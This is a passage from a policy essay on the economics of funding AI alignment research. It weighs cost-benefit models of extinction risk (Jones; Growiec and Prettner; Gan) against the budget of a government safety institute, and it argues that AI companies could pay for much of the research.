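However, a third of the simulations recommended spending nothing. Jones gives a rough rule that spending is worthwhile only if

e × T × W > 1,

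where e is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, W falls to 0.06 and the result to 0.3, so the model recommends no spending at all. A sceptic could use the same model to argue against the Alignment Project.

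The model is a poor guide for either side to a budget as small as AISI's. In its main case, the first pound spent is only about 7% more effective than the last pound of a programme costing 1% of GDP a year. Returns to real research probably fall much faster, because good people and ideas run out. A small programme could therefore be worthwhile even at risk levels too low to justify any spending in the model, while a £29 billion programme could waste most of its money.

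Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the underinvestment in alignment "colossal". They calculate that even if the risk is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do, so it doesn't show how much a government should spend on research that may fail.

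The best argument for funding some theory now is that it takes time. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety knowledge acquired early protects against more of the future danger. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but the point about timing is sensible. If ministers wait for proof that AI systems have become too capable to supervise, mathematicians may have only months to work on problems that take years to solve.

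AI companies, rather than taxpayers, could provide the extra money. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Companies have far more money and computing power than AISI, and they create the risk. A government that wanted much more alignment research could make them pay for most of it, and use public grants for theory that no company has a commercial reason to fund.
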